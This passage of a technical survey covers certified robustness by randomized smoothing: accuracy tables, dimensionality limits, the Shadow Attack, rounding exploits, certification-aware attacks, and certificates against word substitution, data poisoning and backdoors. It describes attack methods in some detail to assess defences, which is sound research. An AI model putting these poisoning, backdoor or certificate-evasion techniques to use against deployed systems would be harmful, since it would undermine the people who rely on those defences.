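Each method uses more noise for the larger radii. Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25 at a radius of 0.5, σ = 0.5 at radii of 1.0 and 2.0, and σ = 1.0 at a radius of 3.0. The diffusion methods appear to have used σ = 0.5 for the first two radii and σ = 1.0 for the others, judging by the clean-image accuracy reported with each result.

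Much of the progress came from larger classifiers and better denoisers. The comparison doesn't list the data used to pre-train the classifiers, so some of the gain may also come from extra training images. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so a figure like 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is closer because all the methods use the same classifier design, a ResNet-110. It includes SmoothAdv, a method from 2019 that trains a network on adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier:

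| Method | Pre-trained denoiser | σ | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | No | 0.25–0.5 | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| SmoothAdv | No | Not listed | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | Yes | 0.25–0.5 | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier trained on cleaned pictures | Yes | 0.25–0.5 | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
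| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Yes | Probably 0.5 | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Here too, the σ values for the diffusion methods are inferred from their accuracy on clean images, and the table doesn't mark which methods used extra training images. With the classifier unchanged, the diffusion denoiser does about as well as Cohen and colleagues' original method. SmoothAdv, which is six years older than the newest method in the table, still has the highest figures at the two smaller radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their method on 500 images, so its lead of 2.7 percentage points at radius 0.75 is within the margin of error. Its lead of 7 points over SmoothAdv at radius 1.0 is more convincing.

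## Where does a certified model still fail?

Even when its certificate holds, a model may have mislabelled the original input, or an attacker may fool it with a change that people hardly notice but that is larger, in the chosen norm, than the certificate covers. The certificate itself can also be false if the software doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

### What does a radius cover if every pixel can change?

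An L2 radius guarantees very little when an attacker spreads the change over the whole picture. Changing each of d values by e gives an L2 size of e · √d, so an L2 radius r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√d. √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528.

| Certified L2 radius | Guaranteed change to every value, CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed change to every value, 224 × 224 photograph |
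|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 0.33 levels |
| 1.0 | 4.6 levels | 0.66 levels |
| 2.0 | 9.2 levels | 1.3 levels |

At an L2 radius of 0.5, the certificate for the photograph covers a change of one level, the smallest an 8-bit image can store, to at most about 16,000 values, or 11% of them. Covering a four-level change to every value, a common test on ImageNet, takes a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 noisy runs the radius can't exceed about 4σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.5 times the range from black to white.

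An L2 certificate also holds for L1, because a change's L2 size is never larger than its L1 size. But it gives no L0 guarantee if its radius is below 1, because moving a single value from 0 to 1 has an L2 size of 1. Cullen and colleagues warn that a certificate can create a false sense of security when its norm differs from the attacker's.

### Can a different kind of noise avoid this loss?

Cohen and colleagues suspected in 2019 that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Three papers from 2020 found that for L-infinity, smoothing can do little better than dividing the L2 radius by √d, where d is the input dimension.

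Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give a short proof for noise drawn independently for each value. Suppose a network labels pictures by their total brightness. Independent noise partly cancels in the total, so its standard deviation is only σ√d. But an attacker who brightens every value by e raises the total by e · d. With σ = 0.25, brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by one level moves the total by 0.87 standard deviations. The same change to a 224 × 224 photograph moves it by 6.1 standard deviations, so the noise no longer hides it.

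A real network is unlikely to work this way, but a smoothing certificate has to hold for every network that gives the same label shares. If the top label has share p and the runner-up has share q, Kumar and colleagues prove that no independent, symmetric noise with a continuous distribution can certify an L-infinity radius above

σ / (2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q), for p of at least ½

For shares of 0.90 and 0.05, this limit is 2.70σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 1.46σ/√d, so the best alternative could certify at most about 1.85 times as much. At σ = 0.25, the limit is 3.1 levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 levels on the photograph.

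Another noise distribution could still help if the network classified pictures with that noise more accurately. Kumar and colleagues tested this by retraining CIFAR-10 classifiers on noise of different shapes. For a fixed σ, the shape had almost no effect on how often the classifier correctly labelled noisy copies of the median picture.

They also tested whether larger pictures tolerate more noise. On CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels with σ = 0.12, the classifier's accuracy on noisy copies rose enough with size to outweigh the loss from the extra dimensions. But larger pictures usually come with harder tasks. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the L2 radius hardly grew, so the L-infinity radius shrank almost as fast as √d grew.

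Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent. Suppose the noise has to protect every prediction whose top label leads the runner-up by more than g, whatever the network, against L-infinity attacks of size r. Their argument has three steps:

1. The noisy versions of a picture and of any allowed alteration must be hard to tell apart. Otherwise, some network could tell them apart and change its label.
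2. To hide a shift in one direction, the noise has to spread in that direction by an amount comparable to the shift's L2 length.
3. At least d/2 directions at right angles to one another contain a shift that has an L-infinity size of only r but an L2 length of at least r√(d/2). The noise has to spread in all of them at once.

Adding up the directions with Pythagoras' theorem gives an average squared noise per value of at least

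r² · d · (1 − g) / (800 · g²)

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, with r = 8/255 and g = 0.5, the noise must have a typical size of at least 0.61 for a 224 × 224 photograph. The same formula requires only 0.09 for CIFAR-10. Blum and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, so the true requirements are probably higher.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a method using only the label probabilities under noise can't certify useful accuracy at L-infinity radii that shrink more slowly than 1/√d. This holds even if the noise distribution changes from picture to picture. Kumar and colleagues had recommended noise that adapts to the input, but this result means that adapting the noise can't by itself remove the dependence on dimension.

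The obstacle applies only to norms above L2. For L1, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1.0 with uniform noise; the best earlier result, with Laplace noise, was 40%. Adding the training penalty that Li and colleagues had proposed raised the uniform-noise result to 55%. Uniform noise works especially poorly for L-infinity, though. By Kumar and colleagues' bound, its certified radius is below 2√3 · σ/d, which at σ = 0.25 is 0.07 pixel levels on CIFAR-10.

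A certificate can avoid these limits by using more information about the network. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel could take, calculates the range of every later value, and checks whether the top label could lose. Cullen and colleagues note that this requires changes to training and needs more time and memory as the network grows. Even on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, an interval method by Sven Gowal and others certified 50.0% at an L-infinity size of 2/255, compared with 62.6% for smoothing, in Blum and colleagues' 2020 comparison.

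### What about rotations, colour shifts and stickers?

A norm is calculated from the change in each pixel value, so a change that looks small to people can have a large norm. If a 224 × 224 photograph has one vertical edge between black and white, moving the scene sideways by one pixel switches 224 pixels between black and white. Each pixel has three colour values, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the L2 norm of the change is √672, or about 26. A small rotation has a similar effect along every edge in the picture.

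Brightening every value in that photograph by 10 levels has an L2 size of 15. A white sticker of 10 × 10 pixels on a black background covers 0.2% of the picture and has an L2 size of 17. Even turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1.73, which is more than many ImageNet certificates cover.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) gives an example using an earlier method that keeps a picture's brightness fixed and changes its saturation until the model makes a mistake. In this example the saturation fell to zero, leaving a grey version of the same picture.

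Researchers have built separate certificates for stickers and some other kinds of change, but each covers only the changes it was designed for. An attacker can use a kind of change that the operator hasn't covered, or combine several.

### How can a wrong label get a certificate?

Ghiasi and colleagues designed an attack that makes a certified model return a wrong label together with a large certified radius. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the norm of the perturbation α. It searches for a large change that looks natural by minimising

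J(x + α) + λ₁ · C(α) + λ₂ · TV(α) + λ₃ · D(α)

J is the model's error with respect to a chosen wrong label, averaged over noisy copies of the altered picture. Reducing J makes the model give that label to more of the noisy copies, which produces a larger radius. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalises a change in the average level of each colour channel, TV penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, and D penalises differences between its red, green and blue parts. The λ values set the weight of each penalty. The resulting perturbation resembles soft patches of light and shade. In one case, it changed the model's label from black swan to hook.

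The attack used 400 noisy copies and 300 search steps against Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers. It found an adversarial example for every test picture on which the model gave an answer. When Ghiasi and colleagues forced the perturbation to be purely grey, it still succeeded on 98.5%. These are the average certified radii:

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered pictures | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
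| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked pictures received larger radii on average, but this is not true of their own ImageNet results at the two higher noise levels. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels to save computation. On CIFAR-10, an operator who trusted only predictions with a large radius would have favoured the attacked pictures.

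This is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' theorem. The certificate for the altered swan guarantees that every picture within the radius of the altered picture is also labelled a hook. The original photograph lies outside that radius, so its label can be different.

The certificates force the attacker to make a larger change. If the original has a certified radius of r₁ for "swan" and the altered picture has one of r₂ for "hook", no picture can lie within both radii, because the model would have to give it both labels. The attacker must therefore move the picture by at least r₁ + r₂. With the average CIFAR-10 radii at σ = 0.5, that is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, this comes to about 5 levels per value, and a smooth change of that size is easy to overlook.

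A certificate does protect the operator if nobody can change a picture by more than r, the operator knows this, and the picture that arrives has a certified radius of at least r. The original then lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same label. But an operator who sees only the picture that arrives usually cannot check how far it is from the original.

### Can certificates help an attacker?

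An attacker can also use a certificate to narrow the search for an adversarial example. If the current picture has a certified radius of 0.4, no smaller step can change the label, so the search can skip those steps. The *Certification Aware Attack* from *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information to look for the smallest successful change. It found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

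Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the answers, but it wouldn't stop a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure privately.

Cullen and colleagues also considered treating a small radius as a warning sign, because adversarial examples often lie close to a boundary between labels and so might tend to receive smaller radii. They call this a heuristic with no theoretical backing, and the Shadow Attack results on CIFAR-10 show that an attacker can reverse the pattern. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable signal an operator can act on.

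### How much accuracy does certification cost?

Smoothing protects against small changes to a picture by adding much larger random noise, and the network has to recognise the noisy picture. In a CIFAR-10 test, Blum and colleagues wanted robustness to an L-infinity change of 2/255, which has an L2 size of at most 0.435. They used noise with σ = 0.12, which typically moves a picture by an L2 distance of 6.7, or 15 times as far.

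Blum and colleagues' model was 78.8% accurate on ordinary pictures, while undefended networks of that period reached about 95%. An earlier smoothed model by Hadi Salman and others had 82.1% ordinary accuracy and 60.8% certified accuracy. Compared with that model, Blum and colleagues' training method gained 1.8 percentage points of certified accuracy but lost 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy, which could be a bad trade for an operator who rarely faces attacks.

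Smoothing may also harm some classes more than others. Suppose each input is a single number, one class occupies a strip, and another class occupies everything on either side. Near the edges of the strip, more than half of the noisy copies can land outside it, so smoothing makes the strip narrower. A strip 1.5σ wide shrinks to about 0.93σ. If the original strip is narrower than about 1.35σ, most noisy copies land in the other class even at its centre, so the smoothed model never returns the strip's label, however accurate the original network was.

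A trained network's regions are far more complicated, so this example doesn't predict which classes will lose accuracy. But it does show that a model can have a good overall score even when it has almost stopped recognising one class. An operator can check for this by measuring ordinary and certified accuracy separately for each class.

Certified accuracy also depends on the test set. Khilji and colleagues tested a released CIFAR-10 model with ordinary smoothing on the original test pictures and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection meant to resemble them. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the model certified 39.17% of the original pictures and 23.95% of the new ones. Each certificate still holds for its own picture, but the percentage doesn't carry over to other data. Cullen and colleagues add that the standard test sets lack diversity and have geographic and cultural biases, which makes it harder to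 predict how a certified model will perform elsewhere.

### How can rounding make a certificate false?

Proofs about smoothing use exact numbers, but computers round them to a limited number of digits. This rounding can break the Gaussian noise proof's assumption that any noisy picture could have come from either the original or the altered version.

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits, and a picture has 100 values, all 0 (black). The system adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. If a noise value is −0.01234, the noisy value is also −0.01234, which has five decimal places. If an attacker raises every value to 0.1, a noisy value between −0.1 and 0 requires noise between −0.2 and −0.1. The computer stores noise in that range to only four decimal places, so the noisy value also has at most four.

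A network could use this difference. Let it answer "cat" whenever some value between −0.1 and 0 has a non-zero digit after the fourth decimal place:

- On the original picture, about 99.94% of the noisy copies meet this condition, so the usual formula gives a certified radius of about 1.6.
- On the altered picture, no noisy copy meets it, so the label changes.
- The attacker's change has an L2 size of only 1.0, well inside the certified radius.

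Real computers keep more digits, but they also store small numbers more finely than large ones, so the same trick is possible. An ordinary trained network probably wouldn't rely on such tiny differences, but the certificate is supposed to hold for every network, including one that a dishonest supplier built to exploit the rounding.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein showed that attackers can exploit rounding errors to invalidate certificates, and Voráček and Hein published a sound version of randomised smoothing for computer arithmetic in 2023. One sound method relies on digital pictures having only 256 levels. The system picks a fixed step that divides the gap between levels exactly, and rounds all noise to multiples of that step. Pixel values are then multiples of the step too, so the computer can store both as whole numbers and add them without rounding.

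Rounding the noise to whole pixel levels keeps the original proof valid. Adding the rounded noise to a pixel gives the same result as adding exact Gaussian noise and then rounding the sum. Rounding the sum is post-processing, so the usual radius still applies to any altered picture that uses the same 256 levels. A flawed random number generator could still invalidate the certificate, because the proof requires the rounded noise to be drawn with the right probabilities.

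A certificate can still be wrong even if the last step, converting vote counts into a radius, is done carefully. Khilji and colleagues tracked the rounding error in this step and always rounded in the safe direction, but they acknowledge that this doesn't check how the computer generated the noise or ran the model. Software can also depart from the proof in larger ways, as with the released model that discarded noisy copies with uncertain predictions but kept the usual formula.

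Differential privacy researchers have dealt with rounding errors since at least 2012. Cullen and colleagues suggest that certification should follow the example of OpenDP, an open-source privacy project that checks both its code and its proofs. They consider most existing certification software research code that isn't ready for deployment.

### Does certification amount to security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certificates may so far provide more "security theater" than security. They worry mainly about how people will interpret the word "guarantee". An operator who believes that a model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other protection.

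They also think a radius means little without context. A distance of 2 may reach many pictures of other classes in one dataset and none in another. Papers on certification rarely compare how much computation different methods need, and the main public competition covers only methods related to interval bound propagation. An operator therefore has little basis for choosing a method or deciding what radius is large enough.

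Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that even incomplete improvements in robustness help, but they expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They don't measure how often operators misread certificates, and they call for research on how the wording affects users' expectations. If misunderstanding is the main danger, clearer descriptions could remove much of it without changing the mathematics.

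A certificate gives a lower bound on robustness, which testing against known attacks cannot provide. New attacks broke most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues tested, but no new attack can break a valid certificate. A valid PixelDP certificate from 2018 still holds, and later work has only shown that many of the certified radii could have been larger.

I find this reply convincing where something actually limits the attacker to small changes in the certified norm. It is much weaker for a camera on a public road, where anyone can put up a sticker or change the lighting.

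## Does the privacy argument work beyond image pixels?

The privacy argument also works for text and training data, because nothing in its proof depends on pixels. It needs a database made up of records, a rule for which databases count as neighbours, and randomness that hides the difference between neighbours. Researchers have to redefine all of these for each kind of attack:

| Attack | Database | Records | Neighbours | Randomness |
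|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels | One picture | Pixel values | Pictures within distance r | Noise in the picture or an early layer |
| Swapped words | One text | Words | Texts that differ by at most m synonyms | Random synonym swaps |
| Poisoned training data | Training set | Labelled examples | Training sets that differ in one example | Noise during training |
| Backdoor | Training set and one test input | Examples and pixel values | Up to k changed examples and a test input within distance r | Noise in training and in the test input |

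### Swapped words

Gaussian noise doesn't suit words, because no word lies halfway between "film" and "movie". *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) proposed WordDP, which rewrites the text at random instead. Each word has a fixed list of synonyms, and the attacker may replace up to m words with others from their lists. The guarantee doesn't cover inserted words or misspellings.

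WordDP chooses among the permitted rewrites with the exponential mechanism, a standard method for picking privately from a list. If y(X) is the model's output on the text X, each rewrite X′ gets a utility of

u(X′) = e^(−‖y(X′) − y(X)‖₁)

and the system picks it with a probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(X′) / (2Δ)), with Δ = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

This only slightly favours rewrites that leave the model's output unchanged. The paper assumes utilities between 1/e and 1, so at ε = 1 the most likely rewrite is at most 1.65 times as likely as the least likely one. WordDP then averages the model's scores over many rewrites and applies PixelDP's robustness condition with δ = 0, which requires the top score to be more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's.

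Drawing from this distribution exactly would require running the model on every permitted rewrite. A text with 20 replaceable words and one synonym for each has over a million versions. Wang and colleagues therefore draw rewrites uniformly and weight their scores by the formula above. Certifying a film review took 6.25 seconds, compared with 230 seconds for SAFER, an earlier certified method.

The proof appears to have a gap, because it treats the list of rewrites as fixed, while the system builds the list from the text it receives. Suppose a review has ten replaceable words with one synonym each, and m = 1, so the system can draw the original or any of ten versions with one swap. If the attacker swaps the first word, the system can draw nine versions with two swaps, which it could not draw from the original. If a model confidently mislabels only those nine, its average on the original is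 perfect and the original is certified, but at ε = 1 the model mislabels the attacked review. The problem disappears if m is large enough to cover every replaceable word, because all versions of the text then share one list.

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on AG News articles, sorted into four topics. Their certified accuracy curves show that almost no IMDB predictions are certified once ε reaches about 1.5. At that value, a prediction between two labels can be certified only if the top label scores above 95%.

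The percentages in Wang and colleagues' main comparison give the accuracy on attacked texts whose unaltered versions had a certificate, which was at best 97.2% on IMDB and 71.9% on AG News. They describe accuracy on unaltered texts as close to 100%, so valid certificates should have kept both figures near 100% too. The shortfall on AG News could come from the gap in the proof, or from the attack taking its synonyms from the WordNet database, which may not match the lists that WordDP used.

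### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training set before the model learns from it. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) showed that private training limits what such an attacker can achieve. The paper gives every possible trained model a score C, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For example, C could be the squared distance between the trained model's parameters and those of a model the attacker prefers. J(D) is the average of C over the training noise when the training set is D.

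1. Suppose the attacker changes one record and turns D into D′. For any threshold t, privacy gives P(C > t) on D ≤ e^ε · P(C > t) on D′.
2. Adding up these probabilities over all thresholds, as in the PixelDP proof, gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′).
3. Repeating this for k changed records gives

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D), for C ≥ 0

At ε = 0.1, an attacker who changes ten records can't reduce the average cost below e^(−1), or about 37%, of its original value. The attacker would have to change at least seven records to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth.

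If the attacker instead wants to increase the model's error on chosen test inputs, then by the same argument the average error can grow by a factor of at most e^(kε). With the same ε and k, an error of 5% could rise to at most 13.6%.

The guarantee is weaker when δ is above zero, because each changed record can also reduce the cost by a small fixed amount. Suppose costs range from 0 to 1 and the average starts at 0.5. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound falls to zero at 86 changed records and gives no guarantee beyond that.

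These limits apply to the average over training runs, so a particular model can turn out worse. An advantage over PixelDP is that only training has to be random, so the finished model can make predictions without added noise.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two private learners, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished parameters. The attacks worked when enough examples were poisoned, but they achieved less than the theory allows. They suggest that private training may protect better than their proof shows. But a stronger attack might close the gap.

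### Backdoors

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, so a certificate against it has to cover both changes at once. For example, an attacker might add training pictures that teach a model to label anything with a small mark in the corner as a cat, and later put that mark on a picture of a dog.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies that a label stays the same if the attacker changes at most k training examples and moves the test input by at most r. Each vote comes from a randomly trained model looking at a noisy copy of the input. For each source of randomness, the method computes a privacy profile δ(ε), which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. This is the largest hockey-stick divergence that an allowed attack can cause. The method combines the profiles numerically and certifies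 the label if

max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − q − δ(ε)) > 1

Here p is the top label's share of the votes and q is the runner-up's. The part with p is the lowest share the top label can have after the attack. The part with q is the lowest combined share that all labels except the runner-up can have after the attack. If the two parts add up to more than 1, the top label still leads.

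The calculation is simplest for Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training set into N parts and trains one model on each. Changing k examples can affect at most k of the N models. With Gaussian noise σ on the test input, the top label's share after the attack is at least

(1 − k/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − k/N)) − r/σ)

Suppose there are 100 models and the top label has 90% of the votes. Treating all other labels as one, the formula gives these radii for the test input:

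| Changed training examples | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 40 | 0 |

With 40 changes, the attacker may control 40 of the 100 models, which is enough to reduce a 90% share to 50% without changing the test input.

The paper also uses DP-SGD, the usual method of private training. At each step, DP-SGD takes a random batch, limits each example's influence on the update, and adds Gaussian noise. The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128 from 50,000 pictures, and the noise had a standard deviation of three times that limit. At these settings, the paper finds that a step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 ÷ (128/50,000), or about 1,170 times the limit.

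This gives a rough estimate of how much poisoning the method can tolerate. Over eight passes through the data, or 3,125 steps, changing k examples gives a Gaussian privacy parameter μ of about 0.048k. A label with 90% of the votes stays certified up to a total μ of 1.28, which corresponds to about 26 changed examples, or 0.05% of the training set. With ten changed examples, the certificate would still cover a change of 1.19σ to the test input.

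The experiments measure certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for different numbers of changed examples. The main drawback is that certifying DP-SGD requires training many models to estimate the vote shares, though an operator can do this before deployment.

Rose and Oprea also limit how much the attacker can change each poisoned picture. Their system draws a random "bag" of training examples, adds noise to the pictures and trains a model on them. It does this 10,000 times for MNIST and 1,000 times for CIFAR-10. Most bags contain few poisoned pictures. If 2% of the training set is poisoned and each bag holds 50 examples, the average bag contains one poisoned picture, and 36% of bags contain none.

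If a bag contains s poisoned pictures, and the attacker can change each of them and the test picture by at most r in L2 size, the total change is at most r · √(s + 1). Rose and Oprea calculate the divergence for each possible s and average the results, weighted by the probability of each s. This keeps the calculation manageable despite the enormous number of possible bags.

On MNIST-17, a two-class version of MNIST, they certified over 45% of test digits with 2% of the training set poisoned and an L2 limit of 1 per picture. RAB, an earlier method, certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. RAB adds noise to the whole training set and keeps every poisoned picture, so its noise has to grow with the square root of the number of poisoned pictures.

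Telling two digits apart is easy, and the benefit of limiting the size of each change fades quickly. In poisoning tests on full MNIST that left the test images unchanged, an L2 limit of 2 gave almost the same certificates as bagging with no limit. Randomly flipping training labels helps against an attacker who can change labels, but it improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks.

### Private training and certified predictions in one model

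Private training and PixelDP each offer a protection that the other lacks. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, tried to provide both protections in one model with a method called StoBatch. It keeps two separate budgets:

- The training budget limits how much one training example can affect the model's parameters. Training uses up this budget, and the post-processing property then covers any number of later predictions. By Ma and colleagues' argument, it also limits poisoning.
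- The robustness budget limits how much a small change to a test picture can affect its average scores. It applies to each prediction separately.

Combining existing methods isn't enough, because adversarial training computes new examples from the private pictures, and these examples can reveal which pictures are in the training set. StoBatch adds noise to the training pictures before computing adversarial examples from the noisy copies, so the privacy guarantee extends to those examples by post-processing. For predictions, it adds up the guarantees from noise in the input and in a hidden layer and applies PixelDP's robustness condition. Phan and colleagues report that StoBatch notably improved the robustness of private networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

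However, their privacy accounting seems to confuse the distances used for the two budgets. They assign ε = 1/b to Laplace noise of scale b on the training pictures. That is correct if a picture changes by an L1 distance of 1, but the training budget has to cover replacing a whole picture. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a replacement can change each of the d values by 2, which gives ε = 2d/b. For an MNIST digit, this is 1,568 times the ε they assign.

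### Can a robustness certificate provide privacy?

A model's answer can reveal something about the person who asked. Suppose a health app recommends insulin to a user whose age, sex and height are public. Someone who sees the recommendation may be able to narrow down the user's body mass index.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses robustness certificates to limit this kind of leak. If every input within distance r of the user's data gets the same label, nobody can use the label to tell those inputs apart. An input has Robust Privacy with radius r and failure probability β if the model's label is provably constant within distance r of that input, with confidence of at least 1 − β.

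Suppose an observer sees the label and has to guess which of two equally likely inputs within that distance produced it. If the certificate holds, the label doesn't help and the guess is right half the time. Even if the observer always guesses correctly when the certificate fails, the overall success rate is at most

(1 − β) · ½ + β = ½ + β/2

With β = 0.001, the observer is right at most 50.05% of the time. For a single hidden attribute, such as body mass index, the guarantee means that an interval of length 2r around the true value is consistent with the label.

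Jin and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing. In a task with one sensitive numerical attribute, smoothing increased the median range of values consistent with the label from 23.50 to 29.96 (27%). Using more noisy copies per query improved both privacy and accuracy but took more computation.

The effect was much larger against model inversion, in which an attacker submits many artificial inputs and adjusts them until they resemble the training data. Smoothing reduced the success rate of one such attack on a face classifier from 73% to 4%. At a setting where the attack succeeded 21% of the time, the smoothed model was 98.4% accurate, while a model trained with DP-SGD for similar protection was 61.7% accurate.

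That comparison doesn't make smoothing a substitute for private training, and Jin and colleagues don't present it as one. DP-SGD protects the training records even if someone obtains the model's parameters, whereas smoothing only limits what someone can learn from the model's answers. The theorem also covers only a single released label, so the result for model inversion, which uses many queries, is empirical. The attack relied on small changes to its inputs, and an adaptive attacker might do better with larger ones.

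Smoothing didn't stop model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of the model on its outputs for many queries. The privacy guarantee is weakest for people close to a boundary between labels, because their certified radius is small. Publishing the radius along with the label would show an observer how close a person is to that boundary.
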